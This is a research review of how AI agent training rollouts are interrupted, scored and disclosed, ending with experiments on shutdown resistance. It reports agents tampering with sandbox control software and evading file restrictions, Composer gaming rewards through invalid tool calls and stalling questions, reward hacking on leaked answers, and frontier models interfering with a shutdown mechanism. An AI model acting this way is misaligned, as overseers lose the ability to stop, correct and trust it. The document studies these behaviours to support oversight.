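The platform can't protect a rollout from everything the agent does. In one case, an agent searched every file on the machine for a piece of text, read a special system file and crashed the operating system's kernel. In another, an agent crashed the kernel by running attack commands inside its own container that were meant for a separate target machine. Unlike preemptions, these crashes depend on the agent's behavior.

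Agents also tampered with the platform. They sent forged requests to the program that runs their commands and tried to replace the standard command shell. After the engineers restricted access to files, one agent tried to get around the restriction and corrupted the file system, which forced it to shut down. Huang and colleagues report that these agents were searching for answers to their tasks, and describe no attempt to prevent a pause. Still, the episodes show that models in training sometimes explore the control software around them, which a random search of a sandbox would rarely do.

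### A fault that changed the agent's plan

In *Belayer*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) injected faults with a probability of 0.5% into an existing agent-training setup to study what happens when recovery fails or is missing. The faults affected about 9% of rollouts, as expected if each rollout had about 19 independent chances of a fault. They also visibly affected the model's performance curves on held-out tasks.

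A fault can mislead the agent as well as waste time. In one of their examples, they injected an out-of-memory error while an agent was looking for a bug, and the error message reached the agent as ordinary output from its command. The agent took it for a problem with the task, changed its next action and never exposed the real bug. The rollout was not cut short, but the agent's mistake could mean it missed the reward.

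With group comparison, an agent could learn from such errors, for example, to rerun a command before believing an out-of-memory message. This habit is useful on unreliable machines, but it would not make the injected fault any less likely.

Faults can also leave the sandbox in an unknown state. If a container crashes while a command is running, the command may have finished, done nothing or done part of its work. Running it again could repeat a change, and skipping it could leave out a change that later steps depend on.

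Belayer, a system built by Zhou, Hu and colleagues, saves the files, running programs and agent's text together in one checkpoint. It does this between commands, usually while the model is writing its next reply and the sandbox is idle. A checkpoint becomes available only once all its parts are complete. After a crash, Belayer creates a new container from the latest checkpoint and gives the model the matching text. The model then generates new actions from that point.

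To test this, the researchers ran scripted sequences of six actions and killed the container at arbitrary moments. In all 593 trials where the kill interrupted a sequence, the final state matched that of an undisturbed run. Of these, 530 resumed from a checkpoint, and 63 started over because no checkpoint was ready. The method covers only what is inside the container, so it can't undo a message sent to an outside service.

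With a 1% chance of failure per action, restarting failed rollouts from scratch lengthened the generation phase by 48.7% on average, compared with 1.5% when Belayer recovered them. Belayer also keeps a standby text-generation engine that takes over in about one second after a crash, and it saves the model's tokens in blocks of 256.

After a rollback, unlike a log replay, the model generates its next actions again and may choose different ones. This does little harm if a random machine fault caused the crash. But if the agent's own command crashed the container, the rollback deletes that command from the record and gives the agent another try. The update then can't discourage the command, because the finished rollout contains only commands that didn't crash the container. Training systems that restore checkpoints therefore need the same rules for attributing faults as systems that drop rollouts.

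### When a pause has a cost

The table sorts these methods by what the agent can observe and by which rollouts reach the update.

| What happens to the unfinished rollout | Example | What the agent can observe | Effect on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continues from a log, with the same weights | *DeepSeek-V4* | At most a gap in the clock | None |
| Continues under newer weights | Fu and colleagues, *Intern-S2-Preview* | At most a gap in the clock | Several model versions in one rollout |
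| Starts again from the prompt | *SortedRL*, in one mode | Nothing | More short rollouts |
| Leaves training with its whole group | *K2-Horizon* | Nothing | Fewer tasks that need long rollouts |
| Returns to a checkpoint, and the agent acts afresh | Zhou, Hu and colleagues | At most a gap in the clock | Actions since the checkpoint disappear, including those that caused a crash |
| Continues after an unrepaired fault | The injected memory error | An error message, or files that don't match its text | Possibly lower reward |

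In the first two rows, the pause is seamless. The agent's text and files are intact, and its final reward is what it would have been without the pause, apart from ordinary randomness and the change of weights. This is close to what Orseau and Armstrong wanted, since an interruption that doesn't change the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it. Seamless pauses add nothing to exposure, though they are probably the most common interruption-like event in asynchronous training, ahead of budget limits, because each weight update stops every answer in progress.

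A pause is harmless only if every relevant clock stops too. Suppose a rollout has a 90-minute limit and has used 60 minutes when the scheduler preempts the job for two hours. If the harness counts those two hours, it ends the rollout as soon as the job resumes and scores it as a timeout. The agent might also read the time inside its sandbox, conclude that the deadline has passed and submit unfinished work, much as agents in SINGULARITY-BENCH stopped hours early after misreading the clock. In either case, the agent couldn't have prevented the preemption and could only have reduced the loss by finishing sooner or saving a usable patch along the way.

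Restarts and dropped groups are different because no reward is attached to the interruption. They change which behavior the model practices, so an agent can finish training with less experience of long tasks without ever having been penalized for one. This could look like a learned preference for finishing early, which is the opposite of trying to keep running, but it would be evidence of missing data.

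## Human intervention and deliberate interference

A person could stop, obstruct or correct an agent on purpose, either directly or through a script or a second model. Within training, such interference would be the closest thing to the shutdowns that worry safety researchers. Limits, faults and schedulers also stop rollouts, but without anyone deciding that a particular agent should stop.

What the agent learns from an intervention depends on how it affects the reward:

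- If a stop ends the rollout without a score, it has the same effect as dropping a crashed rollout.
- If a stop lowers the score, and the agent can make stops less likely, training favors whatever does so.
- If someone corrects the agent and the task continues, training can teach it to accept the correction or to get around it, depending on which earns more.

### How developers make environments in bulk

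Hand-built tests for agents contain a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, far too few for reinforcement learning. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical post, describes a method common to ten systems that produce tasks automatically. Developers take source material, have software or a language model turn it into tasks, check that each task runs, and filter out the useless ones.

Some of these systems start from real software projects. SWE-smith installs a working project and changes its code until a previously passing test fails. The broken project becomes the task, and the failing test becomes the verifier, the program that scores the result. One project can yield hundreds of tasks. R2E-Gym searches projects' histories for small bug fixes, which can change at most five files (not counting tests) and 100 lines.

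In other systems, language models write nearly everything. AgentWorldModel has produced 1,000 environments, each with its own database. A model writes the code and repairs it when it fails to run, and more than 85% of the environments build on the first try. For Endless Terminals, a strong model attempts each new task 16 times, and the developers keep only the tasks it solves at least once, which removes about half of those that had built successfully.

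Barber and Denain, writing for the research organization Epoch AI in early 2026, gathered prices from 18 people in the industry. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, and a high-quality replica of a product like Slack can cost about $300,000. They also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, reports that simpler copies of websites cost about $20,000 each and that OpenAI bought hundreds of them.

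Running the tasks costs money too. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a rollout uses 500,000 tokens at $15 per million, so one long rollout costs roughly $7.50. It also assumes 64 rollouts per task, which brings the cost to $480 per task in each training run, or $2,400 if developers reuse the task five times. These are rough figures, and Mechanize has an interest in persuading developers to buy expensive tasks.

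### Why automation might make interference rare

The case for expecting little deliberate interference has four steps:

1. People can't watch individual rollouts, because there are too many.
2. They would gain little by stopping one, because a bad rollout is cheap and still useful.
3. Most deliberate interference would therefore have to come from a script or a simulated person.
4. Designers rarely add these, because interference makes a task harder to build and score.

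The volume of rollouts supports the claim that people can't watch them all. Amazon's service created sandboxes for about 1.24 million rollouts in two weeks. Spending one minute on each would take about 20,700 hours, or ten years of full-time work for one person.

If an engineer rescued a struggling agent, the algorithm would lose a failure it needs for comparison. At $50 an hour, ten minutes of the engineer's time would also cost more than the $7.50 rollout.

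People intervene in training mostly by changing the system that runs the rollouts. After agents tampered with DeepSeek's sandbox platform, for example, the engineers restricted access to files. Some of Barber and Denain's interviewees also expect tools that let researchers inspect and change rollouts to give feedback. There seems to be no published count of how often anyone does this or how often engineers cancel single rollouts by hand.

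The claim that designers rarely add interference is the weakest step in the argument. Step-DeepResearch and KAT-Coder deliberately injected tool errors, which obstruct the agent without stopping it. Designers who expect their agents to work with people also have a reason to train them with simulated people.

Automatic filters discourage the harshest interference. If a script stopped the agent in every rollout, no attempt would succeed, and a filter like the one for Endless Terminals would delete the task. Tasks with occasional stops would usually pass the filter. If a model solves a task 20% of the time and a script stops half of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts falls from 97% to 81%.

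### Simulated users

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person the agent is working for. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) explains that simulation, which dates back to early dialogue systems, lets researchers train at scale without a person in every interaction. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes simulators with 4 and 9 billion parameters that learned to play users partly from records of human conversations.

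Simulated users can be difficult without interrupting the agent. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) orders them from cooperative users through vague and emotional ones to users with lasting personalities. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) describes training in which researchers removed information that the reward depended on from what users told the agent. Removing it can lower the agent's score but doesn't end the task.

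Users who interrupt appear mostly in tests of finished models. *IHBench* (2026) instructs a simulated caller to cut in while a voice agent is speaking. In *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), the user revises a request partway through a web task, and the agent succeeds only if it meets the revised request. Developers could train on similar tasks, since an environment can be used for both testing and training, but nobody seems to have published how many training environments include such users.

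Training on these tasks could teach an agent to finish before a change arrives instead of adapting to it. Suppose the user changes the request at turn 10. An agent that adapts succeeds 60% of the time, and one that ignores the change always fails, so training favors adapting. But if the agent can rush through the original request by turn 9 and succeed 70% of the time, training favors rushing. Designers could prevent this by delivering the change even if the agent has already said it is done.

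Real users' sessions offer a guide to how common such changes should be. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users redirected the goal in 4.6% of the sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, and in 8.0% of the others. Weighted by how common each kind of session was, the overall rate is about 6.6%.

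Simulated users can also malfunction. According to *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, one remedy is to mask rollouts that failed because the simulated user misbehaved. This treats a malfunctioning user like a crashed server, and both cases require judging what caused the failure.

### Training an agent to tolerate interference

The clearest published case of deliberate interference in training is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a coding model. OpenAI had noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting or overwriting data, when they came across a user's edits during a rollout. It therefore trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a "user model" that made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them.

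The user model obstructed the agent without stopping the task, and the agent could easily remove the obstacle. Training rewarded the agent for leaving the obstacle alone rather than protecting its own work. The earlier models may have behaved as they did because they were trained in sandboxes where nobody else touched the files, so an unexpected change usually meant something had gone wrong. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, and the description doesn't give the number of rollouts that included the user model or the size of the reward.

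Other training encourages agents to pause on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. DReST, which makes a model indifferent to how long it runs, comes closer to training for shutdown itself, though its adoption by companies is so far only a proposal.

Opponents could also interfere on purpose, but the one in GenEnv, a training system, only sets tasks that the agent should solve about half the time. OpenAI's cyber range, which is a test, had no defenses that might disrupt the model.

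### Learning from live use

Some developers also train on customers' use of the product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, does this with its model Composer. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and tests the result. Each cycle takes about five hours and uses billions of tokens. Simulated environments remain the main way to train such models, but Jackson and colleagues consider the user the hardest part to simulate.

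Jackson and colleagues also clearly report an agent escaping bad scores by getting its work discarded, which was missing from the training runs in the earlier discussion of scoring. Cursor originally threw out examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by scoring those calls as negative examples. Jackson and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but the case shows that training can reinforce ending an attempt when doing so hides a failure.

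In another case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The Tennis agent avoided penalties in much the same way by never serving. Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward. Otherwise, Composer's rate of editing would have dropped sharply.

Jackson and colleagues mention dissatisfied follow-up messages as a measure of quality, but they don't say whether the reward counts a user pressing stop. The table compares the published evidence on each kind of intervention.

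| Intervention | Effect on reward | Published evidence in training |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stops the rollout, and the system gives no score | None directly | Operators at Amazon ended jobs by updating machines, but they weren't targeting the agents. No count of deliberate stops |
| Someone stops the agent, and the system lowers its score | Negative | No clear case. Live training like Cursor's could include it |
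| Someone corrects or obstructs the agent, and the task continues | Depends on how the agent responds | OpenAI's conflicting edits, simulated users, injected tool errors |

### How often people interrupt deployed agents

In studies of coding products, a "turn" runs from a person's message until the agent stops, so it can include dozens of the single-command turns described so far. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, interrupted about 5% of these longer turns, while experienced users interrupted about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without approving each step. Anthropic suggests they had replaced step-by-step approval with watching and intervening when necessary.

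Baumann and colleagues found a similar rate in the Claude Code sessions they studied, where users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7% of turns, users let the agent finish and then objected, for instance by correcting it or reporting a failure. The participants were early adopters working on public projects, so the rates may not hold for everyone.

A low interruption rate per turn can affect many sessions. The sessions averaged about 13 user messages. If every session had 13 turns and each turn had an independent 4.5% chance of interruption, about 45% of sessions would include at least one interruption. The true share is probably lower, because session lengths vary and interruptions may cluster.

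Anthropic also used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions by cause:

| Reason for interrupting | Share |
|---|---|
| To give missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

If a developer trained on live use and scored every interruption as a failure, the agent would often be penalized when it had done nothing wrong, at least in the 19% of cases covered by the last three reasons. The agent could lower the rate by working faster or making fewer mistakes, but it might also learn to finish a questionable step before the user noticed, or to describe its work in a way that gave the user less reason to step in. Interruptions in such training would be common and reduce reward, and the agent would have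 some influence over the user's decision to interrupt. However, the 5 to 9% rates come from use, and nobody seems to have published how many of those interruptions enter training.

Interruptions are common in real use partly because people haven't fully described what they want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites a study of 11,579 coding sessions in which developers rarely specified the task at the start and instead refined their requests along the way. A training task, by contrast, normally has to be specific enough for an automatic verifier to score. Customers also have more reason to interrupt, because an agent that continues in the wrong direction wastes their time and money and may damage real files, whereas in training the sandbox limits the damage.

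In some deployed sessions, the agent does not resume after a user stops it. Baumann and colleagues examined the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings and found that one of the most common problems was a user interrupting before the agent had produced anything useful. In most interactions, the user can send a new instruction and the agent continues.

*Serving a Revisable World* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA software for replacing one of an agent's plans with another. If a coding agent has started changing an interface and the user tells it to keep the existing one, the server has to stop the old plan's output from reaching the user, but it can keep the results of reading the project's files. By contrast, a training system that resumes a preempted rollout has to preserve the unfinished answer.

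The NVIDIA researchers distinguish this replacement from a pause, after which the same work resumes, and a final cancellation, after which nothing follows. In one month of records from coding agents, they found 751 cases in which a stopped turn was followed by a new task in the same thread within an hour. The cases came from 345 pieces of work, about 2.2 each. They don't report the total number of turns, so the interruption rate is unknown. The interruptions were clustered, with 24 in the busiest two minutes. When the researchers replayed that period on an ordinary server, only three of the nine final plans produced any output before the test ended, compared with all nine when they used their software.

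## What developers have disclosed

Developers have written a good deal about which events cut rollouts short, less about how the system scored the affected rollouts, and very little about how often these interruptions occurred. An outsider needs all three to work out a training run's exposure to them.

### Length limits at Cursor

Cursor, which sells a proprietary coding agent, discusses rollouts that exceed the maximum length in unusual detail in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). It tried masking them out of the update in small experiments, saw no benefit and kept them in. Earlier results conflict, according to the report's review. One team found that masking made short and medium answers clearer and more accurate but helped little on the longest reasoning tasks. Another found that it made the model's output grow too quickly.

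The second result is some evidence that the mask, and not only the zero score, caused SWE-Master's training run to collapse, though the models and tasks differed.

Cursor also made the limit harder to reach. When a rollout grows long, Composer 2 writes a summary of its work so far and continues from that. On hard tasks, it often does this more than once. Every token in the rollout, including the summaries, receives the final reward, so training reinforces summaries that led to success and discourages those that lost important information.

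Other parts of the reward push toward finishing early. Cursor subtracts a penalty for effort, $x$, a weighted combination of the tokens, tool calls and turns in a rollout:

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

The settings $k$ and $q$ control the shape of the penalty curve. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, for example, the next unit of effort adds about 1 to the penalty at the start, 0.25 after 15 units and 0.1 after 99. An agent therefore has a stronger incentive to finish an easy request quickly than to cut a long job short. If Composer 2 tends to stop early, this penalty could be the reason, even if nothing ever interrupted it during training.

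Cursor doesn't divide advantages by the spread of rewards in the group, because doing so greatly magnifies small differences when every rollout is equally correct. This also weakens small penalties for interruptions. In the earlier example of 15 wrong patches and one timeout scored −0.2, the timeout's advantage was −3.87 with the division and would be about −0.19 without it.

The services that ran Cursor's model and its coding environments had "many cases" of partial or full outages during training. The training job survived them, but Cursor does not say how many outages there were or how many rollouts they affected. Cursor saves snapshots of each environment's memory so that, if the job fails, it can restore the agent's work and send it for scoring. It also saves groups of scored rollouts with their advantages and the version of the model that produced them.

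Cursor evaluates how well a model handles interruptions and user feedback in the middle of a rollout. Cursor chose the test cases to bring out this behavior and wrote scoring guidelines for them. The evaluation shows that Cursor cares about the behavior, but not whether similar interruptions occur in training.

### Published limits and a published rule

Some reports give limits but not how often agents reach them. Alibaba's *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes coding environments that Alibaba researchers used to train Qwen3-30B-A3B. They later applied the method to their flagship model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. In the experiments, an agent could take up to 200 turns and use up to 128,000 tokens of context. That allows an average of 640 tokens per turn, slightly less than SWE-Master's 720, so an agent that reads long files would run out of context well before turn 200.

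The researchers first ran the untrained model on the tasks and removed those that were too easy or too hard. This probably lowered the share of rollouts that reached a limit, because agents tend to work longest on tasks they can't solve. A script determined the reward, which was pass or fail. An agent cut off at turn 200 could still earn full credit for a correct patch, but only if the system ran that script on the agent's code at that point.

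*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), from an open research project that publishes recipes for training agents, describes a system that masks temporary sandbox and network errors and gives a reward of 0 for timeouts, replies it can't parse and running out of memory. The system retries up to three times, waiting between 60 and 600 seconds. The agent has 30 minutes and no turn limit, and the tests have two minutes.

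This rule sorts failures by type, much as Pu and colleagues sorted them by cause, but failures of the same type can have different causes. Each sandbox has only 2,048 megabytes of memory. Anthropic's study of a coding test found that models could exhaust a tight memory limit by installing standard data-science packages. Under the OpenThoughts rule, an agent that did so would earn 0 and learn to prefer lighter tools. The agent could avoid that loss, but it might also earn 0 because a slow machine pushed it past the 30-minute limit. If the timeout rule also covers the two-minute limit on tests, an agent could write a correct patch and still earn 0 because the tests ran too long.

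### Sandbox counts at Moonshot

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, using its own sandbox software, AgentENV. The launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), left the details of training to a later technical report. Moonshot AI released AgentENV on July 27, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). AgentENV runs each environment in a Firecracker microVM, a small virtual machine that isolates the agent more strongly than a container does.

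*AgentENV* reports that its software can start or resume an environment from a snapshot in under 50 milliseconds and handles 1.5 million container images in production. Resuming this quickly lets the system suspend an agent that is waiting for the model without adding much delay. It also makes seamless pauses easier, because the system has less reason to discard a rollout when it needs the machine for something else.

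*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's secondary account of the technical report, puts the number of sandboxes used for agent training at 51 million. Amazon's campaigns used 3.13 million. If Kimi K3's sandboxes had failed to start at the same rate as those in Amazon's campaign A (0.27%), about 138,000 would have failed. At campaign C's rate of 8.8%, about 4.5 million would have.

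Even a known failure rate would not give the number of interrupted rollouts, because some sandboxes only run tests and others fail before an agent starts work. According to Huang and colleagues, one unit of DeepSeek's platform serves about 3 million sandboxes a day, nearly as many as Amazon created in two weeks. The same problem applies to DeepSeek's total, which includes evaluations as well as training.

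### The developers compared

The table compares these disclosures with those from earlier sections. It includes Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, because Yan and colleagues cite its *GLM-5* report as an example of training that handles environment failures. A dash marks a point that remains unsettled, though the developer may have disclosed it.

| Organization | Document | Events named | Figures | Treatment of affected rollouts |
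|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | *DeepSeek-V4*, June 2026; Huang and colleagues, September 2026 | Preemption, hardware faults, kernel crashes, service outages | Individual incidents | Pause and resume |
| Z.ai | *GLM-5*, 2026 | Environment failures | — | — |
| Kuaishou | *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, July 2026 | Timeouts, crashes, wrong test results | 16% of early rollouts had a sandbox failure; timeouts spoiled 6–7% of rollouts, later below 1% | — |
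| Upstage | *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, 2026 | File-system errors, container crashes, stale rollouts | — | Drop, then repair or discard the group |
| NVIDIA | *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026 | Engine, sandbox and tool failures | Shares of software failures | — |
| Amazon | Yan and colleagues, October 2026 | Failed starts, lost jobs, command faults | 0.27 to 30.5% of starts, by campaign | Retry, then resample |
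| Moonshot | *AgentENV*, July 2026 | Pauses and snapshots | 51 million sandboxes, according to codepointer | — |
| Alibaba | *SWE-Universe*, February 2026 | Turn and context limits | The limits themselves | — |
| Cursor | *Composer 2 Technical Report*, March 2026 | Length limit, outages | "Many cases" of outages | Keep over-length rollouts in the update |
| OpenThoughts | *OpenThoughts-Agent*, June 2026 | Timeouts, memory, parsing, sandbox and network errors | The limits themselves | Mask infrastructure errors, score the rest 0 |

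Only Kuaishou and Amazon give failure rates, and Kuaishou counts rollouts while Amazon counts starts. Cursor and OpenThoughts explain scoring more clearly, but neither gives the share of rollouts that its scoring rule affected.

### The closed laboratories

Earlier sections describe some related evidence published by OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives a scoring rule for one kind of deliberate interference, conflicting edits by a simulated user, but not how often the rule applied.

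Anthropic has measured how memory limits affect scores on a coding test and how often customers interrupt Claude Code. Both are useful comparisons for training, but neither involves a model learning from the interruption. A company's tests may also have different time and memory limits from its training runs.

The documents described here don't give enough information to calculate exposure for any model from either company or from Google DeepMind, though any of the three may have disclosed more elsewhere. Commercial secrecy does not rule out this kind of disclosure, since Cursor also sells a proprietary product and has published how it treats over-length rollouts.

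### Why reports cover some faults and omit others

Teams have most reason to investigate faults that worsen their results. Kuaishou audited its rollouts after tuning the learning algorithm did not improve the reward curve. Pu and colleagues reported their repairs to AppWorld along with a gain of about 26 points. Neither team set out to measure what its model was learning about interruption.

Developers also pay close attention to faults that give an agent reward it hasn't earned. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a training run in which developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. They had audited the environments before training, but found that the real test was increasingly capable agents trying to maximize reward. One public environment returned the names of hidden tests in its feedback, another exposed the correct fix in the project's history, and a third left reference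 solutions on a branch inside the sandbox. Others had broken tasks, including one collection that lacked the solution programs 982 of its tasks needed.

A leaked answer is worse for training than a random crash. An agent that finds the answer earns a reward, and the update makes it more likely to look for the answer next time. A crashed rollout that the system drops wastes perhaps $7.50, on Mechanize's figures, and teaches the agent nothing directly. *Avalon-M1* also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that cheating learned in production coding environments spread to other misbehavior, including sabotage. This result is more worrying than the limited spread in the reward-hacking experiment described in the first section, and it gives developers a safety reason to audit rewards.

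*LEGO-RL* (2026), a system for training coding agents inside unmodified commercial-style harnesses, also protects the reward. A privileged helper process that the agent can't modify enforces the network restrictions. The system hides a project's history while the agent works and restores it for scoring. It packages the software that the tests need into the environment, so a failed download can't change the result.

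Yan and colleagues published an unfavorable result about changes to their own grading system. The modified system checked tasks before training, reused grading sandboxes and required authentication. Across six pairs of training runs, the solve rate on held-out tasks averaged 2.33 percentage points lower with the modified system than with the original (95% interval, 0.43 to 4.22 points lower). A second statistical test gave a weaker result ($p=0.0625$), and the team could not identify a cause because it had made several changes at once.

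The same engineers measured how often correct work gets the wrong score. They graded 500 reference patches under different conditions, and the verdicts on 15 of them varied. For 11 of those, blocking outgoing network traffic changed the verdict. An agent whose correct patch failed for this reason would lose reward without being interrupted, and a crash count would not include the failure.

Missing logs explain part of the pattern. Pu and colleagues didn't count their dropped rollouts, and Amazon's campaign D counted retries as new starts. Amazon's published rates also exclude timeouts from before its campaigns, when it used a managed sandbox service with a default limit of 30 stop requests per second. When mathematics and Python rollouts ended together, their stop requests reached about 117 per second, including retries, and rollouts timed out.

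Developers have disclosed even less about the agent's influence over interruptions, and most of it concerns access control. Amazon's sandboxes carry no credentials for the system that creates and deletes them, so a coding agent can't simply ask that system to keep its sandbox running. However, the agent's commands run with full administrative rights inside a container that shares the machine's operating system kernel, and Amazon's engineers don't claim that this setup would stop a malicious neighbor on the same machine.

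People and agents use the same management interface on DeepSeek's platform. Requests to delete a sandbox or change a user's resource limits must pass an authorization check, so whether an agent can extend its resources depends on its permissions. Authorized agents can create subprojects and pass on part of their own quota, but they can't grant permissions they don't hold. Agents also build environments on the platform as well as train in them, and DeepSeek gives builders and training agents separate accounts to keep answers from leaking.

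These disclosures cover what an agent is allowed to do. None of the reports appears to include a count of how often agents tried to affect a time limit, a stop command or the process that enforces either. DeepSeek's engineers describe several cases of tampering, all aimed at finding answers.

### The numbers that would settle the question

A developer could answer most of the question about a training run with five numbers or sets of numbers:

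1. The share of rollouts that each kind of event stopped, paused or reset, with retries linked to the original rollout.
2. The share of those rollouts that the system scored, masked, dropped or reran.
3. The reward the affected rollouts received, compared with uninterrupted rollouts of the same tasks.
4. The change in each of these shares as training progressed.
5. The number of rollouts in which the agent tried to change a limit or interfere with whatever enforced it, including failed attempts.

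Publishing only one of them can mislead. Suppose a run contains 10,000 rollouts. The system pauses 3,000 of them for a weight update and resumes them without loss. Another 600 reach a turn limit and score 0. A further 250 crash, of which the system drops 200 and mistakenly scores 50 as failures. If no rollout belongs to two of these groups, the developer could truthfully report any of four rates:

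| What the developer counts | Rollouts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every interruption-like event | 3,850 | 38.5% |
| Events that ended a rollout early | 850 | 8.5% |
| Events whose cost reached the update (exposure) | 650 | 6.5% |
| Exposure the agent could readily have avoided | 600 | 6.0% |

The third number on the list shows how much reward the agent lost to the turn limit. If all 600 rollouts that reached the limit would have failed anyway, a longer limit would not have helped. If a quarter of them held correct patches, as in SWE-Master's early training, 150 rollouts missed a reward because of the limit.

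If the share of rollouts reaching the limit fell over time from 6% to 2%, the agent might have learned to finish sooner, or the engineers might have repaired slow machines. Running an early saved version of the model on the repaired system, as a control, would show which. If the early version still reached the limit 6% of the time, the drop would come from the agent.

Some developers already store much of the necessary data. Cursor's saved groups include advantages and model versions. DeepSeek's platform records every command and its result, so its engineers could search for attempts to kill a timer, much as Amazon's engineers searched 211,625 rollouts for suspicious test files. The OpenThoughts project offers the full log of its training run on request and specifies the exact code versions, so outsiders might be able to count the timeouts and memory failures themselves.

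An outside auditor could estimate a 2% interruption rate to within half a percentage point, at 95% confidence, from a random sample of about 3,000 rollouts, if interruptions occur independently. Outages affect many rollouts at once, so a real audit would need a larger sample, drawn from across the whole run. Tampering is harder to rule out. If an auditor found none in 3,000 rollouts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.1%, or about 260 cases in a run the size of Pu and colleagues' AppWorld experiment. An auditor who also had the code that decides which rollouts to drop could check whether tampered rollouts were likely to be missing from the sample.

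## What shutdown tests show about training exposure

Outsiders can rarely sample a developer's training rollouts, but they can test its finished models. A model that interferes with attempts to shut it down may have learned to do so because it lost reward whenever its work was interrupted during training. Several experiments have found such interference, but whether it is evidence about training depends on what else could have caused it.

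### Thirteen models and a list of math problems

Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen language models for *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*. Each model had to solve a list of math problems, requesting them one at a time. According to Thorstad, the model received a notice partway through that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a trial as resistance if the model interfered with the shutdown mechanism and answered later problems.

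Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow it. An instruction in the user's message to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when the message added that the instruction applied even if shutdown interfered with the task. Its rate fell to 2% when the instruction was given priority over "literally any other instruction".

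Models were also consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials (95% interval, 96 to 98%) despite an explicit instruction not to. The 97% probably comes from a system-prompt version, because the highest rate Thorstad gives for an instruction in the user's message is 72%.

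Thorstad thinks most of the remaining problem lies with Grok 4 and that the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also points out that the study used only one task, in which resisting did no significant harm. More exposure to interruption in training could explain why Grok 4 resisted so much more than GPT-5 after an instruction, but so could weaker training in following instructions.

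### The same test with clearer priorities

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built a similar environment for Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter measure. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, a model counted as complying only if it requested the next problem immediately after the shutdown notice. Trying to submit its answers early or save its work was scored as a failure, so the team's rates aren't directly comparable with Palisade's.

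| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Immediate compliance in 1,000 trials |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It might receive a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |

Whenever the warned model failed to comply, it mentioned finishing the task, or at least not losing its progress, in its written reasoning. The clearer wording also removed the behavior in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials each. In another version, the shutdown request arrived after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

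Palisade's own clarified prompts had not completely removed resistance. When the DeepMind team tried them in its environment, they worked less well than its own prompts, which the team took as further evidence that the models are very sensitive to wording. In a small replication published by BlueDot, an AI safety training organization, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 trials with one of Palisade's prompts (Palisade had reported 23.4%) and never resisted with DeepMind's wording. Zero in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, and the DeepMind team expected that resistance could reappear in a modified environment.

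Some readers disputed the team's interpretation. One argued that the models did understand why avoiding shutdown would help, but cared more about explicit instructions. On that view, clearer wording suppresses one harmful behavior but leaves the reasoning that produced it intact. Another said the original warning wasn't very ambiguous, since a student taking a quiz who had been told to let someone take the pen wouldn't hide it.

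A member of the team replied that an escape room was a better comparison, because a player who hears that taking a key will end the game may assume the warning is part of the puzzle. Gemini's reasoning offers some support for this. When Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 89% of trials with an advance warning and 33% of trials without one.

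The critics may be right that the model reasoned its way to resistance, but as discussed earlier, a model could do that without having lost reward to an interruption. One reader suggested replacing the math task with a goal instilled by fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The team member expected this to produce stronger resistance, but the team didn't run the experiment.

### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

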